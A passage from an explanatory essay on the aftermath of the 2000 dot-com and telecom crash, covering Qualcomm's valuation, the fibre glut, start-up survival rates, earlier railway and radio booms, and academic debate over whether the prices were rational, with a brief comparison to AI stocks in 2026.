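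Growth on that scale came later, for a while. The two divisions' combined sales grew about 40% in fiscal 2003 and 28% in fiscal 2004. Profit per share for fiscal 2003, excluding the investment division, was $1.42 (Qualcomm, 2003). Before cutting their forecasts in June 2000, Snyder had expected $1.49 for fiscal 2001 and an analyst at Bear Stearns had expected $1.40. The two measures of profit may not match exactly, but the business reached roughly the level the two analysts had expected, two years late.

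The forecast cuts were small. Snyder lowered the fiscal 2001 earnings forecast by 15%, from $1.49 to $1.27 a share. The share price fell from 120 times the old forecast at the January peak to 48 times the new one on 15 June. Snyder liked the business but told CNNfn that "the euphoria over CDMA got well ahead of reality".

### A P/E of 60 after an 87% fall

Qualcomm's shares still did not look cheap in 2002. Ticker League puts their P/E at 59.4 for that year, based on fiscal 2002 profit of $360 million. On the day of the low, the trailing P/E was more than 200, because Qualcomm had earned only $0.11 a share in the year to June 2002. It lost $0.10 a share in the first three months of that period and earned $0.21 in the next nine (Qualcomm, 2002).

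| Profit per share used | Amount | P/E at $23.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, four quarters to June 2002 | $0.11 | 216 |
| Adjusted, yearly rate of the forecast for the June 2002 quarter | $0.88 | 27 |
| Reported, fiscal 2003 | $1.01 | 24 |
| Without the investment division, fiscal 2003 | $1.42 | 17 |

The write-downs explain the gap, because they had cut reported profit well below what the chips and patents were earning, much as the strike did at Alder Pumps. But Qualcomm took write-downs three years in a row, so a careful investor would not have ignored them altogether. The ratio of 24 is therefore fairer than the ratio of 17, although nobody could have known it in August 2002.

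The explanation for the fall also depends on the measure of profit. On reported earnings, profit per share and the P/E each fell by nearly two-thirds between the peak and the low. On adjusted earnings, profit per share rose by about 40% while the P/E fell from 292 to 27. The adjusted explanation is closer to the truth, because investment losses of about $2 a share cannot account for half of a $155 fall in the share price.

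Qualcomm's orders did not collapse the way Cisco's did. Strong demand reduced its chip inventory by 27% in fiscal 2002, and six weeks after its shares hit their low, it forecast record shipments of 20 million chips for the quarter (Qualcomm, 2002). By 20 November 2002 the shares were at $39.15, up 65% from the low but still 78% below the peak.

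## What survived the crash, and who gained from it?

The crash did little harm to the internet or the mobile phone. The carriers' fibre-optic cable stayed in the ground, but its builders often lost it to creditors or to buyers who paid a few cents per dollar of its original cost. About half of the internet start-ups in one large sample were still operating in 2004. People who used the networks gained the most, whether or not they had ever owned shares.

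### Use kept growing

The figures for internet users below come from the World Bank's *Internet users for the World*. Those for mobile phones come from its *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in World*, which has a gap from 2000 to 2004. UN News' *Number of cell phone subscribers to hit 4 billion this year* (2008) supplies the mobile figure for 2000. The mobile figures for 2001 and 2002 are subscriber counts from UMTS World, a mobile-industry website, divided by world population. The backbone estimates come from Odlyzko (2002) and cover the main American long-distance links. The last column, from Odlyzko, in *The Exaflood*, shows traffic on ESnet, a research network run by the US Department of Energy.

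| Year | Internet users per 100 people | Mobile subscriptions per 100 people | US backbone traffic in December (terabytes) | ESnet traffic in June (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5,000–8,000 | 8.8 |
| 1999 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 10,000–16,000 | 18.8 |
| 2000 | 6.7 | 12 | 20,000–35,000 | 35.7 |
| 2001 | 8.0 | 15 | 40,000–70,000 | 43 |
| 2002 | 10.5 | 18 | – | 103 |
| 2003 | 12.2 | – | – | 166 |
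| 2004 | 14.0 | – | – | 282 |
| 2005 | 15.6 | 33.9 | – | 470 |
| 2006 | 17.3 | 41.7 | – | 1,210 |
| 2007 | 20.3 | 50.6 | – | 2,670 |
| 2008 | 22.8 | 59.7 | – | – |
| 2009 | 25.4 | 68.0 | – | – |
| 2010 | 28.5 | 76.6 | – | – |

The first two columns show little sign of a crash. The smallest yearly rise in internet use, 1.3 users per 100 people in 2001, was still growth of 19%. Over the decade, the number of internet users grew from under 400 million to over 2 billion, and mobile subscriptions from under 1 billion to over 5 billion, according to *Increased competition has helped bring ICT access to billions* (2011) by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

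However, the number of new mobile subscribers did fall, which matters to companies that sell phones and network equipment. ITU's *Mobile on the Eve of 3G* (2001) counted 234 million new subscribers in 2000. A table published by UMTS World in mid-2003 shows 208 million in 2001 and 180 million in 2002. Forecasters assumed that the decline would continue, and the table predicted 1.68 billion total subscribers in 2007. There were actually about 3.4 billion subscriptions that year, twice as many. The forecast covered only 77 countries, but those countries had 99% of the ITU's world total in 2000, so almost all of the gap came from pessimism.

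Much of the later growth came from poorer countries. Their share of all subscriptions rose from 53% at the end of 2005 to 73% at the end of 2010, according to ITU's *The World in 2010* (2010). Many of these customers presumably spent far less than the $39 a month that the average subscriber brought in during 2000, so carriers' revenue must have grown more slowly than the subscriber count. UN News also cautioned that the number of subscriptions is not the number of people with phones, since some people have several subscriptions and others share a phone.

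Qualcomm's technology spread too, though more slowly than its shareholders had hoped. At the end of 2010, ten years after the peak, 940 million of the 5.3 billion mobile subscriptions, fewer than one in five, were to third-generation services, which were based on CDMA and on sale in 143 countries. Older CDMA networks accounted for some of the rest. By then carriers in Sweden, Norway and a few other countries were already opening fourth-generation networks, which replaced CDMA with a different way of sharing spectrum. Qualcomm also held patents on that method and continued to collect royalties.

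Internet traffic grew fastest of all. ESnet's traffic rose 75-fold between 2000 and 2007, or 85% a year. Commercial traffic grew more slowly. Odlyzko put American traffic at about 2 gigabytes per person per month at the end of 2006, or 600,000 terabytes a month for 300 million people. That was 9 to 15 times his estimate for December 2001, which implies growth of 54% to 72% a year. In 2008 he put most growth rates at 50% to 60%. If that pace held, world traffic at the end of 2010 was 5 to 6.5 times its level four years earlier.

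### How much fibre was unused?

An optical fibre is a strand of glass that carries no data until someone fits lasers and receivers at its ends, which engineers call lighting it. Digging the trench costs far more than the glass, so carriers lay many more strands than they need.

In June 2001, 5% of the fibre in the ground was active, according to the Deseret News article *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Companies had spent $35 billion in two years to lay 100 million miles of it. Other estimates from 2001 and the next few years range from 3% to 63% because they measure different things.

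| Who made the estimate | What it counts | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch, March 2001 | Capacity of American networks | 3% on average |
| Deseret News, June 2001 | All fibre in the ground | 5% |
| Merrill Lynch, for 2002 | Capacity of American networks | 10.7% on average |
| TeleGeography | Fibre between major American and European cities | About 11% lit |
| TeleChoice | Routes between major cities | 63% at or near capacity |

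The two figures from the investment bank Merrill Lynch come from Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough*. The second is more than triple the first, but traffic only doubled in the roughly one year between them, so part of the change probably reflects a different way of counting. Stephan Beckert, an analyst at the research firm TeleGeography, gave Wired the 11% figure a few years after the crash.

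Carriers disputed the low numbers, arguing that unlit strands were a reserve and that only lit fibre should count as supply. Representatives of the fibre maker OFS Fitel also disputed them, telling Lightwave that the pessimists had misread the research and did not understand how carriers use their networks. According to eWeek's *Study*, the consultancy TeleChoice found excess capacity on only four major routes and concluded that the glut was largely a myth.

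A route can have a few lit strands that are nearly full and dozens of dark ones beside them, so the 5% and the 63% can both be correct. The fall in prices is better evidence that capacity wasn't scarce. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End* (Mark, 2002) reported TeleGeography's finding that prices between major American and European cities had fallen by about 70% a year for three years. A line from New York to Los Angeles that carried 155 megabits a second cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and less than $150,000 in early 2002, a drop of about 92%.

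These price cuts also explain why carriers could go bankrupt while traffic boomed. A carrier whose traffic doubles every year while its prices fall by 70% loses 40% of its revenue each year and 78% over three years. Some carriers were selling below cost by 2002. Beckert said that fear of bankruptcy court was driving prices more than supply and demand were.

### Who bought the networks?

Global Crossing had built a worldwide undersea cable system connecting 200 cities before it filed for bankruptcy at the start of 2002. ST Telemedia, owned by the Singapore government, paid $250 million for 61.5% of the company, and the creditors received the rest, according to Internet News' *FCC Approves Global Crossing Deal*. That price values the whole company at about $407 million.

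The size of ST Telemedia's discount depends on what the network had cost, and estimates differ widely. Global Crossing said it had cost more than $15 billion. Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along* estimated nearly $4 billion, based on the company's SEC filings. ST Telemedia therefore paid between about 3 and 10 cents for each dollar the network had cost, not counting any debts the reorganised company still owed. CRN's *Global Crossing Emerging From Bankruptcy* reports that the company declared $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt. That figure would imply a bigger discount, but Global Crossing later restated its earnings for 2000 and 2001, so its own valuation deserves little trust. In 2011 Level 3, an American carrier, bought Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including its debts.

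Indian companies bought two other cable networks. Reliance paid $211 million for FLAG Telecom. VSNL, part of the Tata group, paid $130 million for the undersea network of Tyco, an American conglomerate, according to Business Standard. The network ran 60,000 kilometres across three continents, and a Tata executive put its assets at almost $2.5 billion, about 19 times the price. At the height of the boom investors had valued the network at more than $3 billion, according to Network Computing's *India's Tata Group Acquires Tyco Network At Bargain Price*. Tyco, which was not bankrupt, wanted to get rid of the business and wrote down the network by $1.2 billion before the sale.

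Fibre makers had only more fibre to sell, and its price was falling. The standard kind fell from $35 a kilometre in 2001 to $15 in 2003, and the world's 47 fibre factories ran at less than half their capacity, according to Laser Focus World's *Optical Fiber Market Still Out of Balance*. Sales of bare fibre dropped by 75% in those two years. Demand also shifted to Asia, which bought 29% of the world's cabled fibre in 2000 and 66% in 2003, while North America's share fell from 40% to 18%.

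### What the cheap capacity carried

Online video is the clearest example of a service that benefited. YouTube opened in 2005, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. At 1 megabit a second, a modest video quality, a 155-megabit line can serve 155 viewers at once, or about 1.36 million hours of viewing a year if it is always full. At the New York–Los Angeles price of 2000, each hour cost $1.33 to carry. At the early 2002 price it cost 11 cents, and at the average revenue that Odlyzko gave for backbone traffic in 2008 it cost about 4.5 cents. Real lines are never full, so actual costs were several times higher in every year, but they fell in the same proportion. A website funded by advertising might pay a few cents an hour, but hardly a dollar or more.

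Bandwidth would have become cheaper even without the glut. Odlyzko estimated that transmission technology was improving by about 50% a year, which cuts the cost of carrying a given amount of data by a third. At that rate, the $1.8 million line would have cost about $800,000 in 2002 and would not have reached $150,000 until about 2006. By this rough estimate, the overbuilding gave customers cheap long-distance capacity about four years early.

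Video also needed fast local connections between homes or businesses and the long-distance networks, and Deseret News noted in 2001 that these were scarce. Even in 2008, home internet customers paid about a cent per megabyte, roughly a hundred times what backbone carriers earned for moving it. The glut of long-distance capacity did not reduce the cost of local connections, and video had to wait until households had broadband.

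The Indian purchases suggest that India's software companies and call centres also gained from the crash. They needed cheap, reliable international lines to serve customers thousands of miles away, and VSNL, according to Tata, had been short of bandwidth. American investors had paid for much of the capacity that the Indian buyers acquired.

### What happened to the companies?

Five well-known companies of the boom had very different fates.

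| Company | Business in 2000 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nortel | Telephone and optical equipment | Went bankrupt in 2009 and sold its divisions to competitors; its patents fetched $4.5 billion in 2011 |
| Lucent | Telephone equipment | Merged with Alcatel of France in 2006; Nokia took over the combined company in 2016 |
| WorldCom | Long-distance and internet carrier | Went bankrupt in July 2002 after an accounting fraud; became MCI, which Verizon bought in 2006 |
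| JDS Uniphase | Optical components | Survived, then split in 2015 into Viavi and Lumentum |
| Amazon | Online shop | Made its first annual profit in 2003; its shares passed their 1999 high in 2009 |

WorldCom's bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time, but its customers barely noticed. UUNET, the WorldCom subsidiary behind the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, kept carrying traffic during the bankruptcy, and Verizon eventually acquired its network.

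JDS Uniphase had the highest price-to-earnings ratio in Siegel's table of March 2000, at 668. It then reported a loss of $56 billion for a single year, a corporate record, according to Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber-optic firms*. Very little of the loss was cash. JDS had bought other companies with its own shares and recorded the purchases at boom-time share prices, so it had to write them down when those prices collapsed. The former owners of those companies did very well if they sold their JDS shares promptly, but badly if they kept them.

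People who argue that buying in a bubble can pay off point to Amazon. Its sales rose twelvefold, from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $34.2 billion in 2010, or 29% a year. Cisco's price at its peak required adjusted profit to rise 24-fold over the same period. Amazon's shareholders also endured a fall of more than 90% and waited almost ten years to get their money back.

### How many start-ups survived?

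About half of dot-com companies failed, though people usually guess around 90%, according to an article on CIO Index. Of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses that opened during the boom, 55% stayed active for at least two years after September 2002.

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*, followed a broader group. They started with 1,142 funding requests that entrepreneurs sent to one American venture capital fund between 1998 and 2002, of which 1,003 came from companies that planned to earn money through the internet. They dropped 205 companies that never opened a website with something to sell and ten with incomplete data, leaving 788. They counted a company as a survivor if it, or a company that had bought it, still offered the same service in 2004.

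By that measure 48% survived. The figure moves with the definition:

| How survival is counted | Share surviving through 2004 |
|---|---|
| As published | 48% |
| The 57 survivors that other companies had bought count as failures | 41% |
| The 205 that never opened count as failures | 38% |
| The 63 whose web records were blocked, which the researchers counted as failures, count as survivors | 56% |

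None of these is close to a 90% failure rate. Another strength of the sample is that it includes companies whether or not anyone funded them. A list of start-ups that had gone public would include only those that had already succeeded once. The researchers thought that, if anything, their archive contained too many weak companies.

It is also normal for about half the companies in a new industry to fail within five years. Goldfarb and colleagues compared the share of companies that closed each year with the same share in four earlier industries.

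| Industry | Period | Companies that closed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1900–1909 | 15% |
| Cars | 1910–1911 | 21% |
| Tyres | 1905–1920 | 10% |
| Tyres | 1921 | 30% |
| Television sets | 1950–1952 | 15% |
| Penicillin | 1943–1954 | 5.6% |
| Internet start-ups | 2000–2004 | 14% on average |

About two-thirds of new companies in established manufacturing last five years, and internet companies did worse. But their failure rate was not unusual for pioneers, and it never reached the 30% that tyre makers suffered in 1921.

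Survival had nothing to do with how much venture capital a company had received. Many venture capitalists believed that an internet company had to grow large before any rival could, and they spent accordingly. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that this belief was wrong for most internet businesses and deterred people from starting smaller ones. In their account, those who did start faced less competition and so tended to last. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because small online companies are also cheap to keep open, and a website that earns its owner a modest living counts as a survivor.

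### Who made money?

A company can survive while its investors lose nearly everything. Goldfarb and colleagues put the fall in the stock market's value at $4.4 trillion, including $1 trillion at Silicon Valley's 150 largest companies. The $35 billion that companies spent on fibre in two years was less than 1% of the total fall. The $4.4 trillion was the difference between share prices before and after the fall, and most of it had never been spent. People who had held their shares since 1995 mostly ended up back where they had started.

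Investors who bought late, including those who arrived in 1999, lost money to the earlier investors who sold to them. Gary Winnick, the former head of Global Crossing, sold $735 million of its shares before the company's troubles began, according to CRN. Early venture investors also did well. One study that Goldfarb and colleagues cite found that a dollar of venture capital put into dot-com companies between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Almost all of the gain came from a handful of companies that investors had backed between 1995 and 1997.

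New start-ups then lost their source of money, whatever their quality. Investors' commitments to internet venture funds fell 98%, from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. No venture-backed internet company went public in the last quarter of 2000.

European governments were among the biggest winners. Carriers paid them $105 billion for third-generation licences, by the ITU's count, or 38% of what all the world's mobile carriers took in during 2000. The carriers' shareholders and lenders supplied the money, and the governments kept it regardless of how the networks performed.

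Customers gained the most in the long run, although there is no good estimate of their total gain. When competition forces the price of a service down towards its cost, the benefit of a new technology passes to the people who buy the service. A business that rented the New York–Los Angeles line in 2002 paid $1.65 million a year less than in 2000, money that others had expected to earn as profit. Cisco and Qualcomm kept more of the benefit than the carriers did, but shareholders who bought at the peak earned only about 1.5% a year from Cisco and 4.3% from Qualcomm.

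### Railways and radio

Two earlier booms followed a similar course. In *Is There an AI Bubble*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) describe a sharp boom in British railway finance in the 1840s that reversed severely when expectations exceeded the returns railways could earn. They also note a similar surge in radio shares before the crash of 1929.

| Boom | Fall in share prices | What the industry did afterwards |
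|---|---|---|
| British railways | Railway shares lost about two-thirds between August 1845 and 1850 | Length of line in Great Britain grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to 6,100 in 1850 and 9,100 in 1860 |
| American radio | Shares of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) lost about 98% between 1929 and 1932 | Share of households with a radio rose from 40% in 1930 to 83% in 1940 |
| Internet and telecoms | The Nasdaq lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 | Internet users rose from 6.7 to 28.5 per 100 people between 2000 and 2010 |

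British railway shares had roughly doubled in the two and a half years before their peak. The network kept growing after the crash because investors had bought shares by paying a deposit and promising the rest in instalments, which companies kept demanding as prices fell. Much of the growth between 1845 and 1850 was therefore paid for with money committed during the boom. Passengers gained a national railway system, but many shareholders received dividends far below what promoters had led them to expect. Odlyzko, who also studied this boom, argued that investors ignored trustworthy figures available at the time, which showed there would not be enough traffic to pay for the planned lines.

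American railways went through something similar a decade later. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) found that railway shares fell more than other American shares before and during 1857, around the time they estimate the country adopted railways on a large scale.

RCA made radio sets, owned key patents and ran a broadcasting network. Its share price rose from about $85 at the start of 1928 to about $505 in September 1929, before adjusting for a split, although it had never paid a dividend on its ordinary shares. Its fall is a less clean test than the railway one because the Great Depression brought down the whole market. RCA's shares lost about 98% of their value, while the Dow Jones industrial average lost 89% over the same period, so RCA's holders kept about a fifth as much of their money as the Dow's. The share of American homes with a radio doubled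 during the 1930s. RCA survived and later became a leader in television, but its shares did not pass their 1929 high until the 1960s.

The radio boom left no glut of networks to sell off cheaply. Radio grew because sets became cheaper and programmes were free to listeners. So not every boom leaves behind surplus infrastructure like that which greatly helped the internet and railway passengers.

### The technologies missing from the list

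People choose railways, radio and the internet as examples because those technologies succeeded, so the examples do not show that a technology always outlives its bubble. Pástor and Veronesi point out the same problem in research on technological revolutions, where researchers know that the revolution happened but investors living through it did not know that it would. Their definition of a revolution includes large-scale adoption, so their cases cannot include a technology that never caught on. They mention airships and direct-current electric motors as technologies that survive only on a small scale.

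Some technologies of the late 1990s boom failed. The Wireless Application Protocol (WAP) showed simplified web pages on mobile phones. Over 100 carriers had launched it by the end of 2000, and about 50 million phones could use it, according to the ITU, but fewer than 5 million people did. It was slow and there was little to do on it. Winstar's broadband over fixed radio links and Globalstar's satellite phones also attracted billions of dollars, but neither came into everyday use as the mobile phone did.

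WAP failed as a particular standard, but it succeeded if it is defined more broadly as an early form of the mobile internet, which billions of people now use on their phones. Japan's largest mobile carrier, NTT DoCoMo, already had 22 million users on its own mobile internet service, i-mode, in March 2001. Almost any technology survived the crash if it is defined broadly enough, but investors had to choose between specific standards and companies, such as WAP and i-mode, or Winstar and the companies that ran broadband over telephone wires.

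A fair test of how often technologies keep growing after a crash would include every technology whose shares soared, even the forgotten ones. The count of 40 American industry booms between 1928 and 2012, of which 21 ended in a crash, comes closest because it selects industries by their share prices rather than their later fame. But it doesn't track the industries' sales, so it can't show how many kept growing.

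## Were the prices of 2000 irrational?

Economists still disagree about whether the prices of 2000 were irrational. The crash does not settle the question, because buyers can pay a sensible price for an uncertain business and still lose most of their money. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi of the University of Chicago made the best-known defence of the prices. The strongest evidence that prices were irrational comes from small internet companies whose shares were hard to borrow or mostly not yet for sale. Cisco was a different kind of company, and the case against its price rests more on arithmetic.

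### Why uncertainty can raise a price

The formula for Alder Pumps, which divides next year's dividend by (r − g), needs a single growth rate. Suppose investors require a return of 10% a year and know that growth will be 6%. The share is worth 1 / (0.10 − 0.06), or 25 times next year's dividend. Now suppose that growth has an even chance of being 3% or 9%. The average growth rate is still 6%, but the share is worth about 14 times the dividend if growth is 3% and 100 times if it is 9%, for an average of about 57 times.

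Three extra percentage points of growth add 75 to the ratio, while three fewer subtract only 11. Because this relationship is convex, investors should pay more for a company when they are less certain about its growth, as long as their average forecast stays the same. Pástor and Veronesi (2006) used this argument in *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?* and answered "not necessarily".

Pástor and Veronesi's 2004 draft of the article has an example closer to the prices of the time. A share trades at 50 times its dividend, and investors require a return of 20% a year. If they know the dividend's growth rate, it has to be 18% to justify the price. If growth is equally likely to be anywhere within about seven percentage points of its average, an average of 13.06% is enough.

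That example depends heavily on its most optimistic outcomes. About 60% of the share's value comes from the one-in-fourteen chance that growth exceeds 19%. The highest growth rate in the range is just under 20%, almost the same as the required return, and a company that grew at that rate for ever would be worth over 7,000 times its dividend. No company can grow that fast for ever, so a serious version of the argument has to let growth end.

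### How much uncertainty did Nasdaq prices need?

In Pástor and Veronesi's full model, a company's advantage over its competitors eventually ends. The model uses book value, which is a company's assets minus its debts as recorded in its accounts, because many technology companies paid no dividend. A company earns a return on equity (its yearly profit divided by its book value) and keeps the profit it does not pay out, so its book value compounds. At some unknown date competitors catch up, and from then on the company is worth only its book value. Pástor and Veronesi assumed this would take 20 years on average for Nasdaq as a whole and 15 for a single company.

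On 10 March 2000 Nasdaq companies traded at 8.55 times book value. Suppose investors expected those companies' return on equity to be three percentage points a year higher than that of companies on the other big American exchanges, and wanted shares in general to return three points a year more than safe bonds (the equity premium). If they had been certain of that forecast, Nasdaq should have traded at 4.87 times book value, according to one valuation model. Reaching 8.55 in the model requires uncertainty of 3.38 points about the average return on equity. Roughly, this means investors thought their forecast had a two-in-three chance of being right to within 3.4 points.

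Was anyone that uncertain? Nobody can observe it directly, so Pástor and Veronesi used volatility as a check. When investors know little, each piece of news changes their estimates a lot, and prices swing more. Without uncertainty, the model gives Nasdaq a yearly volatility of about 25%. The actual figure was 41% in March 2000 and averaged 47% over the year. Several combinations of assumptions match both the price and the volatility:

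| Equity premium | Nasdaq's extra return on equity | Uncertainty needed | Volatility in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 points | 3.54 points | 47.5% |
| 3% | 3 points | 3.38 points | 46.7% |
| 4% | 4 points | 3.32 points | 47.8% |

This check rules out some explanations but not a mania, since prices that follow investors' moods are volatile too.

The extra return on equity is harder to accept. At the end of 1999, Nasdaq companies were earning about 10% on equity and companies on the other exchanges almost 19%. Investors had to expect Nasdaq companies to close that gap and then stay ahead for many years. Analysts did forecast long-term profit growth of 28.8% a year for the average Nasdaq company, against 15.1% for the others. But the Nasdaq companies of 1972 earned only 1.35 points a year more than the rest between 1973 and 1999.

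The outcome was much worse than the forecast. Nasdaq's return on equity fell to about −20% in 2001, partly because companies like JDS Uniphase wrote off their acquisitions. The assumption was optimistic even by the standards of the time, although one bad outcome does not show that the forecast was foolish.

Pástor and Veronesi's model could justify the prices of two-thirds of the 2,691 Nasdaq companies they examined without assuming any uncertainty or extra profitability. The high prices were confined to a minority of companies, including Cisco.

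### Does the argument work for Cisco?

The next table shows what the model needs to match the prices of five well-known companies, with an equity premium of 3%.

| Company | Price divided by book value | Extra return on equity needed | Uncertainty needed | Volatility in the model | Actual volatility, March 2000 and whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11 | None | 4.86 points | 70% | 46%, 69% |
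| Microsoft | 19 | None | 3.84 points | 59% | 57%, 56% |
| Cisco | 39 | 4 points | 3.33 points | 60% | 52%, 70% |
| Yahoo! | 78 | 4 points | 4.40 points | 82% | 75%, 91% |
| Amazon | 88 | About 10 points | – | – | 72%, 103% |

Cisco's four extra points look modest because its return on equity had averaged 47% from 1992 to 1999, against 13% for companies on the older exchanges. The volatility figures are less reliable because the draft gives the same pair for the computer maker Dell, and one company's figures are probably a misprint.

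Cisco's size is a bigger problem for the argument. If its shares traded at 20 times earnings in 2010, Cisco needed a profit of about $72 billion that year to give buyers at the peak a return of 10% a year. Because future profit was uncertain, $72 billion only had to be the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there was a three-in-four chance that profit would grow by 10% a year, to about $8 billion, which is close to what happened. For the average to reach $72 billion, the remaining one-in-four chance had to be of a profit of about $264 billion, many times what any listed company earned in 2010.

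A small company can exceed expectations by much more than a large one can. Pástor and Veronesi calculated that investors gave Yahoo! one chance in 152 of being as profitable over the next 12 years as Microsoft had been over the previous 12, which is not absurd. Uncertainty is therefore a better defence of a small company's price than of Cisco's.

### A crash caused by success

Uncertainty can explain high prices, but not why they fell. In their 2009 article on technological revolutions, Pástor and Veronesi proposed that the internet's success could itself have caused the crash. Their model works in five steps:

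1. A new technology appears, and a few small companies use it. Nobody knows whether it is more productive than the old one.
2. Investors learn from the small companies' profits. Good results raise both their profit forecasts and the share prices.
3. At this stage, a failure would hurt only the small companies. Investors who own many different shares can ignore most of that risk, so they do not ask for a high return.
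4. As the results improve, it becomes likely that the whole economy will switch to the new technology. Everybody's wealth would then depend on it, and spreading money across many shares no longer gives protection.
5. Investors demand a higher return for bearing this risk. That lowers the value of future profits, and near the end it outweighs the good news about the profits themselves.

In Pástor and Veronesi's model, prices rise and then fall even though everyone is rational and the technology works. Nobody can profit from this pattern, because it appears only among technologies that are eventually adopted, and nobody knows in advance which those will be. Only about 2% of the 50,000 technologies they simulated were adopted.

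The internet fits several of the model's predictions. Between 1997 and mid-2002, the Nasdaq's beta, which measures how far the index tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1%, doubled from 1.0 to 2.0. The model predicts such a rise as a technology's risk spreads to the whole economy. Volatility on the older exchanges rose from 8% a year in 1995 to 21% by the end of 2002, and American productivity growth picked up after 2002. But the Nasdaq lost 78%, while the new companies' market value drops by only about half in the version of the model that Pástor and Veronesi matched to the internet.

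### What if companies can adopt at any time?

The bubble in that model depends on Pástor and Veronesi's simplifying assumption that the technology can be adopted only on one fixed date. They reported very similar results when adoption could come at any time. But when Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the original code for *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, they found that with a free choice of date, share prices rose steadily until adoption.

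The disagreement comes from the measure. For the free-choice version, Pástor and Veronesi showed only the ratio of price to book value, which does rise and fall. But if Alder's book value rises from $20 to $45 a share while its share price rises from $60 to $90, the ratio falls from 3 to 2 even though shareholders have made 50%. The ratio falls in the free-choice version because book value grows faster than price.

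Gutierrez and Ready also worked out why the date matters so much. In their approximation, the share price lies between two extremes:

log(price) ≈ w × log(price if adoption never comes) + (1 − w) × log(price if adoption comes today)

Here w is the expected wait until adoption as a fraction of the time left in the model. Good news shortens the wait, which moves the price towards the lower extreme.

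Suppose the price would be $100 if the technology were never adopted and $50 if it were adopted immediately, with 20 years left. If adoption depends on a single decision about to be made, one good result might raise the chance of adoption from 10% to 60%. A refusal is final and counts as waiting all 20 years, so the expected wait drops from 18 years to 8, and the price falls from $93 to $66. If adoption can come at any time, the same result might cut the expected wait only from 10 years to 9. That lowers the price by 3.4%, which better profit forecasts can easily offset.

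Gutierrez and Ready tried 16 combinations of assumptions, and none produced a price bubble when the adoption date was not fixed. They did find bubbles under more extreme assumptions, in which half of a shock to profitability disappears within six months. Profits do not behave like that, so this part of their criticism looks sound. It does not affect the earlier argument about uncertainty, because that argument does not depend on adoption.

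Their second objection is that, if success had caused the crash, prices should have fallen while profits were still improving. Gutierrez and Ready took the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales at the end of 1996. For each month from 1997 to 2002, they compared the share prices with those companies' actual profits and with analysts' forecasts for the next year, both divided by book value. Profitability fell along with prices, and by far more than on the older exchanges. In their 2006 article, Pástor and Veronesi had themselves blamed "an unprecedented decline in the profitability" of Nasdaq companies, which is hard to reconcile with their later model.

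Cisco seems to fit the model at first, because its adjusted profit kept growing for months after its shares peaked, but its orders then collapsed. Qualcomm fits better, but the model requires a run of good news, and Qualcomm's core profit stalled and analysts cut their forecasts.

Gutierrez and Ready did the same for AI, using the shares that five AI-focused funds held in January 2026. Between October 2022 and December 2025, prices and profitability rose together, and profitability rose much more than it did for companies on the older exchanges. According to a survey they cite, about 70% of companies were already using AI in some way, so on Pástor and Veronesi's account the shares should probably have been falling by then. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, the cause is unlikely to be a rise in investors' required returns brought on by the spread of AI through the economy.

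They admit that nobody can calculate the probability of adoption precisely. The choice of shares also makes the result look better, because funds in January 2026 held companies that had done well. The data end nine months before the record of 6 October 2026. Above all, rising profits do not show that a price is fair, since Cisco's profits were also rising in 1999.

### Shares that pessimists could not sell

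If some prices were too high, sceptics may have failed to bring them down because the shares were hard to borrow. A sceptic who does not own a share can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. If too few shares are available to borrow, sceptics cannot trade on their opinions and optimists set the price. In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson looked for signs of this among about 400 internet companies whose shares had returned over 1,000% in the two years to February 2000.

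| | Internet companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that investors had sold short, median | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Yearly interest that short sellers received, average | 4.33% | 5.41% |
| Option prices that implied a cheaper share | 36.0% | 23.8% |
| Shares held by institutions, median | 25.9% | 40.2% |

The second row shows how hard the shares were to borrow. A short seller leaves the proceeds of the sale with the share's lender, who pays less interest on them when the share is hard to borrow. Almost half the internet shares were among the hardest tenth of all shares to borrow. The third row compares the share price with the price of a combination of options and cash that pays the same as the share. If the share costs more, traders can profit by selling it short and buying the combination, so a lasting gap suggests that they could not.

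Borrowing the shares to bet against them cost only about one percentage point a year extra, which would not deter anyone who expected a 90% fall. Ofek and Richardson treat this extra cost as a sign that lenders had run out of shares, not as the true cost of betting against them.

Ofek and Richardson's better evidence comes from lock-ups. When a company first sells shares to the public, its founders, employees and early investors usually agree not to sell their own shares for some months. The end date is public, so the price should not fall just because that date arrives. Ofek and Richardson followed 305 internet companies that went public between January 1998 and April 2000. Compared with an index of internet shares, the average share lost 5.3% in the ten days up to the end of the lock-up and 3.3% in the next ten. The number of insiders selling at each company rose from fewer than one a month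 to about four.

Ofek and Richardson also report a much larger effect, 26%, over the following six months for the period before the crash. That figure is the difference between returns before and after the lock-up, and most of it arose because the shares stopped beating the internet index, not because they fell behind it. The 8.6% effect around the date itself is therefore the safer number. They suggest that the wave of lock-ups ending in 2000 helped to burst the bubble by bringing many sellers to the market at once. The timing fits, but other things happened in the same months.

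None of this can have kept Cisco's price high. The largest company in the sample was worth $132 billion, less than a third of Cisco's $555 billion. Cisco had been public for ten years, and its owners could sell their shares on any day. The median internet company was worth about $1 billion, and much of its stock was locked up. A few thousand enthusiasts could set its price, but it took a great many investors to keep Cisco's price where it was.

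Cisco may still have gained indirectly, because some of its customers were spending money they had raised by selling overpriced shares. Those purchases added to Cisco's sales and profits, which made its P/E lower than it would otherwise have been.

### 3Com and Palm

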